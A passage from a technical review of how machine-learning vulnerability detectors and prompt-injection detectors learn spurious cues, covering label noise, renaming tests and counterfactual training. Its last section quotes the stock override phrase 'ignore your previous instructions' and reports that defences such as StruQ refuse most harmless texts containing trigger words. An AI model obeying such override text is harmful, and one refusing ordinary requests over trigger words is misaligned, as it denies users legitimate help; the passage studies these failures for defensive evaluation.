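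*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a newer audit, gives a less pessimistic estimate of label quality. It used AI agents to rebuild old versions of programs and run attacks on them, and covered all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labelling rules. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%, while most of the rest stayed undecided. About a tenth of the distinct function bodies labelled vulnerable (2,707) are also labelled non-vulnerable elsewhere in the three datasets, so a detector that sees only the function's text cannot get both labels right.

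### What a perfect detector would score

Risse and colleagues tested whether vulnerability detectors need to understand code at all by training a classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, without word order. The classifier used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

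The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged functions that carry the label vulnerable, with recall $R$, the share of functions with that label that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The published scores are easier to judge against two hypothetical detectors. The first flags every function, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of functions labelled vulnerable. The second flags every real vulnerability and nothing else. If a share $s$ of the vulnerable labels is correct, its recall is $s$ and its precision is at most 1, so its F1 score is at most $2s/(1+s)$. The values of $s$ in the table come from the hand-checked samples.

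| Dataset | Flag every function | Word counts | Best published system | Flag only real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

On BigVul, the word-count classifier scores close to the best published system, and both score far higher than a perfect detector would. Only 39 of the 100 sampled labels were correct, so a system can reach a score of 0.96 only by also flagging most of the functions mislabelled as vulnerable. Such a system must be detecting something common to functions changed in security commits, whether or not they contain the flaw.

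The sample is small, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact figure. If half of the labels were correct, a perfect detector would score only 0.67. Even if every label that Zhang and Chen's agents left unchanged is right, $s$ would be about 0.81 across their three datasets and the limit would be 0.90.

On Devign, F1 is almost useless for comparing systems. Nearly half of its functions are labelled vulnerable, so a program that flags every function gets a higher F1 than the word-count classifier and comes within 0.03 of the best system. Accuracy is more informative. Calling every function secure would be right 52% of the time, while the word-count classifier reached 63% and the best system 68%. The word-count classifier therefore achieves about 70% of the best system's improvement over calling every function secure.

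On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier scores barely better than flagging everything as vulnerable, while the best system reaches 0.48. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may have fewer spurious features, though a different simple model might still find some.

The word-count baseline shows that a shortcut is available in BigVul and Devign. The paper states that it has not proved that other systems use this shortcut, but later calls spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the good results. For BigVul, the comparison with a perfect detector supports this stronger claim because it applies directly to the best system, although it does not identify the cue. For DiverseVul, the stronger claim has little support. A word count can also be legitimate evidence, since it includes every call to `strcpy`.

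Other tests also indicate that detectors trained on BigVul learn something particular to that dataset. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that LineVul, a detector from 2022, scored an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul but 0.13, 0.02 and 0 on three other collections. Class balance may explain some of this drop, since only about 6% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, and a model trained on it may flag too few functions in a collection where the share is higher.

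Zhang and Chen tested five detectors on their corrected labels without retraining the detectors. All five scored lower, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. One would expect these drops if the detectors had partly learned to reproduce the labelling errors. Retraining on corrected labels raised the scores of four of the five on each dataset.

Neither test identifies the cues involved. Renaming variables or comparing a function with its repaired version can give more direct evidence, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists six collections of such pairs.

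### Flaws beyond the last token

Detectors can miss information even when the function contains it, because they limit how many tokens they read. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit, and 29% are longer than 1,024. LineVul is built on CodeBERT, the model from the student authorship study, and reads only the first 512 tokens.

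Al Debeyan and colleagues calculated that 69% of the lines marked vulnerable in BigVul lie beyond that limit. Their copy of LineVul still missed only 118 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* that 426 functions in this test set are too long for the input. LineVul must therefore have flagged at least 308 functions without processing them in full. In some of them, the flaw may have been in the part it processed.

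Al Debeyan and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which lines LineVul relied on. They added up the token scores in each line and counted a line as contributing if the total was positive. In 39% of the correct detections, at least one contributing line was a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does. Only 62% of the vulnerable lines contributed.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison, which the paper doesn't give. A line counts as contributing if its total is positive, however small. If half of all lines had positive totals, many functions with comments would have a contributing comment by chance. Similarly, 62% would be a good result if 20% of the other lines contributed, but a poor one if 60% did.

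The explanations still led the researchers to a flaw in BigVul's labels. When they deleted all comments from the dataset, thousands of functions labelled vulnerable became identical to their repaired versions, because the commits had changed only comments. Removing these functions cut the vulnerable class from 10,900 to 7,716. The researchers also added repaired functions to the secure class. After retraining, LineVul's F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

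The higher score does not show that LineVul got better at recognising vulnerabilities. If all the removed functions were among the 61% with wrong labels, about 55% of the remaining vulnerable labels would be correct, and a perfect detector would score at most 0.71.

The researchers also tried a language model that could read 1,024 tokens. It raised recall from 88% to 93% on the original data but lowered it from 95% to 94% on the cleaned data, even though many functions were still longer than 512 tokens. The beginning of a function apparently contained enough information for LineVul to reproduce the cleaned labels.

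### A highlighted `memcpy`

Developers want to know where a flaw is, so some detectors highlight the lines that contributed most to a warning. Pintore and colleagues measured how well such highlights match the vulnerable lines. They scaled each line's relevance $r_l$ to between 0 and 1, set $g_l$ to 1 for lines marked vulnerable and 0 for others, and calculated the overlap:

$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\sum_l\min(r_l,g_l)}{\sum_l\max(r_l,g_l)}$$

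The two best detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 on BigVul, but the overlap between the lines their explanations highlighted and the vulnerable lines was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the explanation method, where 1 is an exact match. Highlighting every line at full strength would give an overlap equal to the share of lines marked vulnerable. Al Debeyan and colleagues put the median share at 7%, so the explanations located the flaw little better than highlighting the whole function would.

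Some of the mismatch comes from how the lines are labeled. BigVul labels the lines that a fix changed, which may not be the lines that caused the flaw. If the flaw is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to label.

One example from Pintore and colleagues is a function called `path_name`, in which a `strcpy` can write past the end of a buffer if a name is too long. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged the function, but its explanation gave the `strcpy` line little weight and highlighted a `memcpy` four lines further down, along with some pointer arithmetic. Of the 10,018 vulnerable Devign samples they counted, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. They suggest that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability.

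To establish that, they would also need the counts for secure functions. If `memcpy` is equally common in secure functions, it doesn't predict the label. The highlights also came from attention weights in the network's first layer, a type of score that Pintore and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

A developer would probably find this warning convincing, because careless use of `memcpy` causes many overflows and the function does contain one. The developer might add a length check to the `memcpy`, leave the `strcpy` alone and consider the problem solved.

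Even if the detector had highlighted the `strcpy` in `greet`, the highlight would not be a diagnosis, because the detector's input doesn't show whether the program checks the length of names. The `strcpy` is the right line, deleting it would remove the danger, and the explanation might be faithful to the detector. But the detector would highlight the same line with the same score in the program that checks every name's length. A highlighted length variable has the same problem if another function sets its value.

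This problem is more basic than the one in the `payload` example, where the explanation could not show whether the link between the word and the label would last. Even a lasting link between `strcpy` and vulnerabilities does not establish whether the function a developer is checking is vulnerable. The highlight can still help the developer decide where to look, provided they then read the callers.

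### Supplying the context

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) shows that detectors need code from outside the function being checked, even for PrimeVul, whose makers excluded fixes that changed several functions. In one of its examples, the repair to a database program looks trivial, but recognising the flaw requires knowing how other parts of the program call the function. The paper also found that simply adding surrounding code does not solve the problem. Risse and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If word counts already earn a high score, a detector can score well without using the extra context.

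Another option is to ask under what conditions a function would be exploitable. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a tool that lists these conditions by prompting a language model to work out what the programmer assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable and what would break it. For `greet`, a suitable report would be that the function overflows if a caller passes a name longer than 15 characters, which a developer can check against the callers.

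On 50 recently reported vulnerabilities, CREED produced a matching explanation for 39. It also produced about seven other findings for every match. Liu and Böhme count all of these as false alarms when measuring the effort of reading the reports, although many seemed reasonable to them. A written condition can be as plausible and as wrong as a highlighted line, so the time needed to check each one matters.

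Running the program avoids much of this uncertainty, because an input that triggers the flaw demonstrates it in context. Zhang and Chen cite a 2025 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which autonomous systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities in programs totalling 54 million lines. Their own agents ran each attack on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code. Zhang and Chen did not treat a failed attack as proof that a function was secure, since the agents might have tried the wrong inputs.

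## Variable and function names in vulnerability detection

Names in code are a hard case because programmers choose them to carry meaning. These two calls both copy bytes from one buffer to another:

```c
memcpy(dst, src, src_len);
memcpy(dst, src, dst_len);
```

Local variable names don't affect how a C program runs, and a programmer could store the destination's size in `src_len`. A careful reader would still worry about the first call, because it seems to copy the whole source whether or not it fits in the destination. Renaming the length to `n` in both calls doesn't change how the programs behave, but the reader then has to find out where `n` got its value.

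A link between local names and vulnerabilities is spurious by Eisenstein's criterion, because renaming a variable never makes a function safe. However, a detector that reads one function has no access to the code that calls it, so a parameter called `user_input` may be its only evidence that a value comes from outside the program. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes the same tension in language models, where names are informative but answers about what a program does should not change when the names do.

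Names can also identify a project or an author. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, imagine junior developers who tend to use the name `myvar` and also make more mistakes. A detector trained on their code could learn to flag `myvar`, and would then flag an expert's code that uses the same name.

### Borrowing names from the other class

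Rahman and colleagues tested three detectors built on language models for code. One of them, CodeBERT, gave a probability of 0.95 that the FFmpeg function `av_fft_init` was vulnerable. After they renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 0.23. They describe the flaw as a memory leak, but the label looks doubtful because the function frees its memory if setup fails and otherwise returns it to the caller, which can free it later. Renaming should not have changed the prediction, whether or not the label is correct.

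The effect of renaming depended heavily on the new names. Random names had little effect, so Rahman and colleagues looked for names common in one class of the training data and absent from the other. They gave vulnerable functions names typical of secure code, and vice versa.

| F1 on BigVul | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Random names | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
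| Five commonest names from the other class | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Replacing a name with a random one removes one clue, but the detector can still use the rest of the function. Replacing it with a name from the other class also adds a misleading clue. A developer who tried only random names could therefore wrongly conclude that a detector ignores names. Testing with names from the other class exaggerates the effect of ordinary renaming, but it is a fair model of someone trying to hide a flaw from a detector.

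There is weaker evidence that names act as signs of which project a function comes from. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained simple classifiers on Devign, whose functions come from FFmpeg and QEMU, and then replaced every name in the test functions with `ID`. For a classifier that used single tokens, average precision fell from 0.634 to 0.525 when the training and test functions came from both projects, but rose from 0.423 to 0.444 when the classifier was trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. Chiu suggests that removing project-specific names reduced spurious correlations.

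Two details undercut this reading. A random ranking of the QEMU functions would score about 0.426, so the classifier had learned nothing that carried over to the new project. A classifier that used only five measurements, such as length and nesting depth, also shifted by similar amounts, although replacing names should not change those measurements. In Devign, the project a function comes from is also a poor clue to its label, since 51% of the FFmpeg functions and 43% of the QEMU functions are labeled vulnerable. A useful clue would have to be narrower, such as a habit specific to one author or one part of a program.

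Renaming variables can also make models that repair code fail. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) took ten functions that three such models had patched correctly and gave the local variables other natural names. The models then failed on 40% to 70% of the functions. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` made a model replace a correct safety check with an irrelevant function call. These percentages are rough because there were only ten functions, and the models had already succeeded on all of them, so results could only get worse.

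### Do the highlighted lines lead to the flaw?

A developer with a single alert may not have time for renaming experiments. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the lines an explanation highlights. It has the same lead author as TOKI, the tool that checks whether highlighted words are related to a class, and uses the same idea of a trustworthy prediction.

UntrustVul works in two stages. Three language models for code vote on whether each highlighted line resembles lines from past vulnerabilities. They learned from about 26,000 such lines in BigVul. The tool then draws a graph of the function's dependencies, which shows where each line can affect a value or decide whether another line runs. A line that looks harmless still counts as relevant if it affects one that looks dangerous. The score is

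$$T=\sum_i\frac{s_i+v_i}{1+d_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the weight the explanation gives line $i$, $d_i$ is the number of dependency steps to the nearest dangerous-looking line, and $v_i$ is that line's weight. For a line that itself looks dangerous, $d_i$ and $v_i$ are zero. Lines that cannot reach a dangerous-looking one are left out of the sum. A low score marks the alert as untrustworthy.

Tung and colleagues illustrate this with `vrrp_print_data`, a function that opens a file without checking for symbolic links in its path. LineVul flagged the function with almost complete confidence, but its explanation gave 45% of the weight to two lines that log an error and only 8% to the line that opens the file. The `if` statement controlling that line got 6%, so the score is $0.08+(0.06+0.08)/2=0.15$. Another detector, SVulD, gave 32% to the line that opens the file and 13% to the `if` statement, for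 a score of $0.32+(0.13+0.32)/2\approx0.55$.

The team tested the tool on about 115,000 correct alerts from four detectors. For each alert, they divided the number of lines that were both highlighted and vulnerable by the number that were either, and called the alert untrustworthy if the result was half or less. This test is strict, since an alert that highlights the only vulnerable line and two others scores one third and fails. In most combinations of detector and dataset, about nine in ten alerts failed.

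UntrustVul's F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.94 are less impressive than they look. Depending on the combination, 64% to 93% of alerts were untrustworthy, so a program that always answered "untrustworthy" would score between 0.78 and 0.96. A better measure is how often the tool ranks a random untrustworthy alert below a random trustworthy one, which it did 70% to 88% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Rahman and colleagues' renaming test, used for the same purpose, scored 26% to 56%.

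Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may accept an alert that highlights a harmless line if the line closely resembles past vulnerable ones. For example, one detector highlighted a `memcpy` in `path_name` when the real flaw was a `strcpy` four lines earlier. The tool would probably accept that alert. It is good at rejecting alerts based on log messages, but weaker at rejecting those based on plausible but harmless lines, which are the most likely to mislead a developer.

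UntrustVul also cannot detect when a detector relies on a variable name within the vulnerable line. If a detector had flagged `vrrp_print_data` only because it associated the variable `dump_file` with vulnerable code, its explanation would still highlight the line that opens the file, and UntrustVul would classify the prediction as trustworthy. Finding that shortcut requires renaming the variable.

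### Removing the flaw and keeping the alert

A vulnerability detector should change its prediction when a flaw is repaired, but not when a variable is renamed. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) built a framework called VIPer to test both. They took the relevant features from SARD, a collection of C and C++ test programs with notes on where each flaw lies, and wrote rules for ten common kinds of flaw. Their spurious features include names and formatting, which earlier studies had linked to false correlations, and instructions that do nothing.

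One rule covers buffers that are too small. In an example from SARD, a program reserves 10 bytes and copies ten integers into them, or 40 bytes on most computers. VIPer makes two kinds of edit:

- An edit that preserves the flaw reserves 9 bytes or copies 41. The alert should stay.
- An edit that eliminates the flaw reserves 40 bytes or copies only 10. The alert should go.

Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD. LineVul and SySeVR process code as tokens, while DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA process graphs of how its parts depend on one another. Edits that preserved the flaw changed the prediction only about 2% of the time, but the detectors still flagged the code after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw. LineVul's predictions never changed under either kind of edit. The same would be true of a program that flags everything, so stability under harmless edits means little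 unless the detector also stops flagging code when the flaw is removed.

Many SARD files contain comments that point out the flaw, and these may have contributed. If the detectors' input included the comments, an edit that repaired the code but left the comment would mislead them.

To test whether LineVul relied on variable and function names, the team replaced them with symbols such as `VAR1` and `FUN1`. Its precision fell by 67.7 points and its recall by only 0.35. It still caught nearly all the vulnerable functions but began to flag many secure ones, so the names had been helping it to recognise secure code. One possible reason is that many SARD test programs have "good" or "bad" in their function names. LineVul had also never trained on code with these replacement symbols, which may explain some of the fall. Retraining it on such code would separate the two effects.

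SySeVR replaces names with symbols before processing code, yet its precision fell by 6.7 points and its recall by 10.4 in the test. If the test had made the same replacements as SySeVR, these scores should not have changed, so it probably altered something that SySeVR normally keeps.

Detectors trained without names can learn other shortcuts. DeepWukong and ReVeal replace names with symbols, but inserting `if(0==1) return;`, which has no effect, cut their recall by 29.0 and 21.4 points. Das and colleagues found 326 SARD files in which the repair was a similar impossible condition, and the two detectors had apparently learned to treat such conditions as a sign of repaired code. DeepDFA, which uses only data flow, was almost unaffected.

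### Four outcomes for a pair of functions

A similar test uses real fixes instead of artificial edits, pairing vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) built a paired benchmark of 26,200 functions and used it to test six detectors trained on ordinary data. On average, the detectors did worse than random guessing.

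For each pair, the detector can get both functions right, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the repaired one. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability $p$. It gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$ and reverses them equally often, so subtracting the reversed share from the correct share gives zero for any $p$. But its F1 is $2p/(1+2p)$, which increases with $p$.

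In September 2026, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reported how language models perform on such pairs. The table shows results for five of the models on 1,000 pairs, with two hypothetical detectors for comparison.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
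| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |
| *Flag everything* | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.667 |
| *Toss a coin* | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.500 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, but its score is barely above that of a program that flags every function, and it classified both functions correctly in only one pair in nine. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both functions were flagged, but only 0.16 with the share in which both were classified correctly. Choosing a model by F1 would therefore mostly mean choosing the one that flags the most functions.

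The coin gets more pairs right than 65 of the 68 models, but it also reverses as many as it gets right. The models rarely reverse a pair because they tend to give both functions the same answer, which 64 of them did more often than chance would predict. The text that the two functions share evidently determines most verdicts, and the few lines that the repair changed have little influence. The shared text includes most of the names, but the study did not test which parts of it mattered.

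Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions also contain spurious correlations. Repairs usually add code, so the repaired function is longer in 87.5% of pairs. Linear probes of the models' activations largely learned to recognise this added code. They ranked the vulnerable function higher in about 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, but in only 55% where the repair had removed code. This weakens the evidence that the models hold information their answers don't use.

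All of these results concern isolated functions, many of which do not contain enough information to determine whether they are vulnerable. AI systems that work with whole repositories can read a function's callers and run the code, and they now find many real vulnerabilities. A low score on pairs does not show that a model would fail to find vulnerabilities when given the whole repository.

### Training on functions with reversed labels

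If a detector relies too little on the lines that determine whether code is vulnerable, developers can train it on pairs of functions that differ only in those lines. Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) did this in *VISION* for improper input validation, a flaw in which a program uses outside data without checking it. PrimeVul had 14,473 harmless functions in this category and only 471 vulnerable ones. They asked GPT-4o-mini to reverse each function's label with as small a change as possible, and discarded edits that failed. This left 13,778 pairs, each containing an original function and its edited version.

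One original asks a network device for its data rate. With a shared line left out, it reads:

```c
int net_get_rate(struct wif *wi) {
    return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, NULL, 0);
}
```

The edited version, labelled vulnerable, accepts a value and passes it on unchecked:

```c
int net_get_rate(struct wif *wi, int user_input) {
    return net_cmd(pn, NET_GET_RATE, &user_input, sizeof(user_input));
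}
```

A detector trained on this pair cannot use `net_get_rate` or `NET_GET_RATE` to tell the classes apart, because both names occur in both versions. But the edit adds the name `user_input` and a comment identifying the vulnerability (omitted here) only to the vulnerable version. If the model often adds such names to vulnerable code, a detector can learn them as a shortcut. A better edit would call the parameter `rate`, or use `user_input` in both versions and check it only in the safe one.

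The label is also uncertain because, as with `greet`, it cannot be determined from the function's text alone. The edited function passes one integer with its correct size, and whether that is dangerous depends on what `net_cmd` does with it.

Egea and colleagues trained a graph neural network on eleven mixes of original and edited functions, from all original to all edited, and tested it on the same pairs each time. To measure worst-group accuracy without knowing the cues in advance, they clustered functions by the detector's internal representations and split each cluster by label.

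| Training mix, original/edited | Accuracy | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 60/40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| 50/50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 85.6% |
| 0/100 | 79.9% | 41.5% | 57.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 50.3% |

A simpler explanation for part of these very large gains is that the detectors learned to recognize code written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions, and people wrote 97% of the harmless ones. If the test pairs have the same proportions, a detector that flagged every function GPT-4o-mini wrote would get 96.9% of pairs right and reverse 3.1%. The detector trained on the even mix did nearly the same, getting 95.8% right and reversing 3.8%.

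Results from the two unmixed training sets are consistent with this. In one set people wrote all the functions, and in the other the language model did, so writing style could not separate the classes. The detectors trained on these sets did worst, though their less varied training data may account for some of the difference. The 60/40 detector reversed no pairs, so it must have used more than authorship. However, only about 3% of pairs start from a real vulnerable function, so a detector could fail on all of them and still get about 97% of pairs right. Egea and colleagues give no separate score for these pairs.

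The explanations for one vulnerable function also changed. When the detector was trained only on originals, its score depended heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. After training on the even mix, the score depended more on `profile_mode_names[mode]`, the array access that lacks a check. This change is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the second explanation would look convincing even if the detector had mostly learned to recognise machine-written code.

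### What each remedy discards

Developers can vary the names in training, hide them, or add pairs in which names don't predict the label.

Renaming variables and functions in the training code teaches a detector not to rely on names, but it also removes the information that names carry. Risse and Böhme found that the benefit is narrow. They altered test code in eleven ways that did not change its behaviour, including renaming. Training on code altered in the same way restored 69% and 66% of the lost performance on two datasets, but training on code altered in a different way made the results worse. A detector trained on renamed code may therefore still be misled by an added line that does nothing.

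Rahman and colleagues kept the original names in the input and tried to cancel their influence. Their detector combines a function with name features from 40 randomly chosen training functions, one at a time, and averages the 40 predictions. On BigVul functions renamed with names from the other class, this raised F1 from 0.19–0.26 to 0.22–0.30, still well below the scores on unaltered code. The paper's headline gain of up to 100% on altered BigVul code is a rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

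**Symbolic names** such as `VAR1` prevent a detector from using the original names, but they also remove the difference between `src_len` and `dst_len`. Careless replacement can remove the names of library functions too. If `strcpy(buf, name)` becomes `FUN1(VAR1, VAR2)`, the code no longer shows that the call copies without checking the length. Das and colleagues suspect that SySeVR loses library names this way and advise replacing only the names of programmer-defined functions. Their results are mixed, since SySeVR responded correctly to every edit that removed an unsafe reading function but to only 18% of those that removed an unsafe writing function.

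Counterfactual training keeps the whole input, so a detector can still use a name where it helps. But developers have less control over the data, because the language model that writes the edits introduces its own stylistic patterns and mistakes. If the model rewrote both versions of each function, its style would no longer help the detector predict the label. Names would no longer help either if they were chosen at random but kept identical within each pair. Neither step would correct a wrong label, so developers would still need to test the detector on real flaws and their repairs.

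The harm from discarding names depends on what other information the detector has. If it has only a single function, the name `user_input` may be the only evidence of where a value comes from, and hiding it removes a real but unreliable clue. A detector with access to the whole program can trace the value to its source, so discarding names harms it much less.

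## Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. An attacker may type it into a chatbot or plant it in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Many developers screen incoming text with a small classifier, which labels each message as an injection or harmless and blocks the ones it flags.

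Attackers often write "ignore your previous instructions" or ask for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These words are real evidence of an attack, unlike the hash-like names that Sophos' customers gave to their test files. But they also appear in harmless requests, such as when a programmer asks whether to ignore a compiler warning.

### Two detectors with the same explanation

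An explanation of a correctly detected attack can't show whether the detector understands how a word is used. Let $i$ be 1 if a message contains "ignore" and $r$ be 1 if it contains "instructions", and compare two made-up detectors that raise an alarm when their score is above zero:

$$f_A=2i+2r-1,\qquad f_B=4ir-1$$

"Ignore your previous instructions" scores 3 on both. SHAP and integrated gradients, with absent words set to zero, give each word a score of 2 on both detectors. The two explanations are identical and look right. On "Can I ignore this warning?", however, detector A scores 1 and raises an alarm, while detector B scores −1 and stays silent. (B is hardly perfect, since it would flag a question about ignoring the washing instructions on a shirt.)

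*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that ProtectAIv2, a leading open detector at the time, classified a programmer's question about ignoring a warning as an injection, with its attention weights concentrated on "ignore". Attention weights are often unreliable, so they are weak evidence on their own. The example still shows why it is useful to test detectors on harmless sentences. If the sentence had been an attack, the focus on "ignore" would have seemed reasonable.

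### Building a test from word ranks

To find such words systematically, Li and Liu ranked all words by frequency, once in a collection of harmless prompts and once in a collection of attacks. For each word $w$ they calculated

$$\Delta r(w)=R_b(w)-R_m(w),$$

where $R_b$ is its rank in the harmless text and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. A large difference means that the word is much more prominent in attacks.

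Difference in rank is a crude measure because a word that moves from 20,000th to 10,000th place gets a difference of 10,000 although it is rare in both collections, while a word that moves from 500th to 5th gets only 495. Li and Liu therefore used GPT-4o-mini to remove words that it did not associate with attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the remaining words from 1 to 5, and those with an average above 3 were kept. This filtering favors cues that people find plausible, so it also discards odd ones that a detector might have learned.

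GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the 113 remaining words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three. The table shows false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracies, and the share of attacks each system caught on two other benchmarks.

| Detector (2024) | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, NotInject | Attacks caught |
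|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2 shows the clearest sign of a trigger-word shortcut. Its false positive rate rose from 13.8% on ordinary text to 43.4% on NotInject, where it was 24% for sentences with one trigger word and 54% for those with three. The first three detectors also flagged most ordinary text, so their poor NotInject scores are weaker evidence of a shortcut. Because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. LlamaGuard3 scored nearly that well but missed most attacks.

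### Deleting the words

NotInject sentences may differ from ordinary prompts in other ways, so comparing the two collections doesn't establish whether the trigger words caused the extra alarms. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They deleted the trigger words from the 113 sentences that had three each and ran the detectors again.

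| Detector | With trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and nearly all of those from PromptGuard2, the successor to Meta's PromptGuard. Deepset's detector raised almost as many false alarms as before, so the trigger words do not explain most of them. Some of the remaining alarms may occur because deleting three words from a short sentence can leave it garbled.

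The study's headline figure, a rise in false alarms of up to 50 percentage points, is less certain. It comes from LakeraGuard, a commercial product whose false-alarm rate rose from 9.1% on ordinary text to 58.5% on the trigger sentences. In 2024, Li and Liu had measured a rate of 20.4% for LakeraGuard on the same 113 sentences. The product or its settings may have changed between the two tests.

Li and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the language model to give its instructions priority over anything in the data it reads. They asked the retrained models to judge whether each harmless prompt was an injection. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7.1% of trigger sentences without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. For Mistral, the figures were 2.7%, 15.0% and 0%. These changes are much smaller than the 40 to 50 points reported in the paper's text for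 both kinds of defence.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports far higher rates for StruQ, which refused 70–71% of harmless texts containing trigger words. One was documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. SecAlign refused only 3.3–6.7% of such texts on general subjects, but 45–65% when they also used security vocabulary. SecAlign seems to have learned a combination of cues, so testing single words would underestimate the problem. The sample had only 61 texts, so the percentages are rough.

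### The second question

Some shortcuts aren't words. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model gave no recognisable answer to each. The results below are for MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Defence | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
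| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injected instructions usually come after the legitimate ones in the training data, so a model can learn to treat any later instruction as injected. The 90% figure is a poor illustration of this, though, because the Llama prompts put the second question in a separate field labelled "input", which these defences probably treat as data. If so, they are supposed to leave it unanswered. The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut because those prompts kept both questions in the same instruction.

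An explanation that scores individual tokens would have trouble revealing this. It could only divide the detector's score among the words of the second question, and if one of them were "override", the reader would get a convincing but wrong explanation.

### The weights of a linear detector

One of the detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a linear model, so researchers can read its word weights directly instead of inferring which words matter, as they must for most detectors. The model counts single words and pairs of words, gives rare terms more influence, and adds up the weighted counts. The terms with the highest weights towards "injection" included "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11), "guidelines" (5.03), "instructions" (4.53) and "hidden" (4.06).

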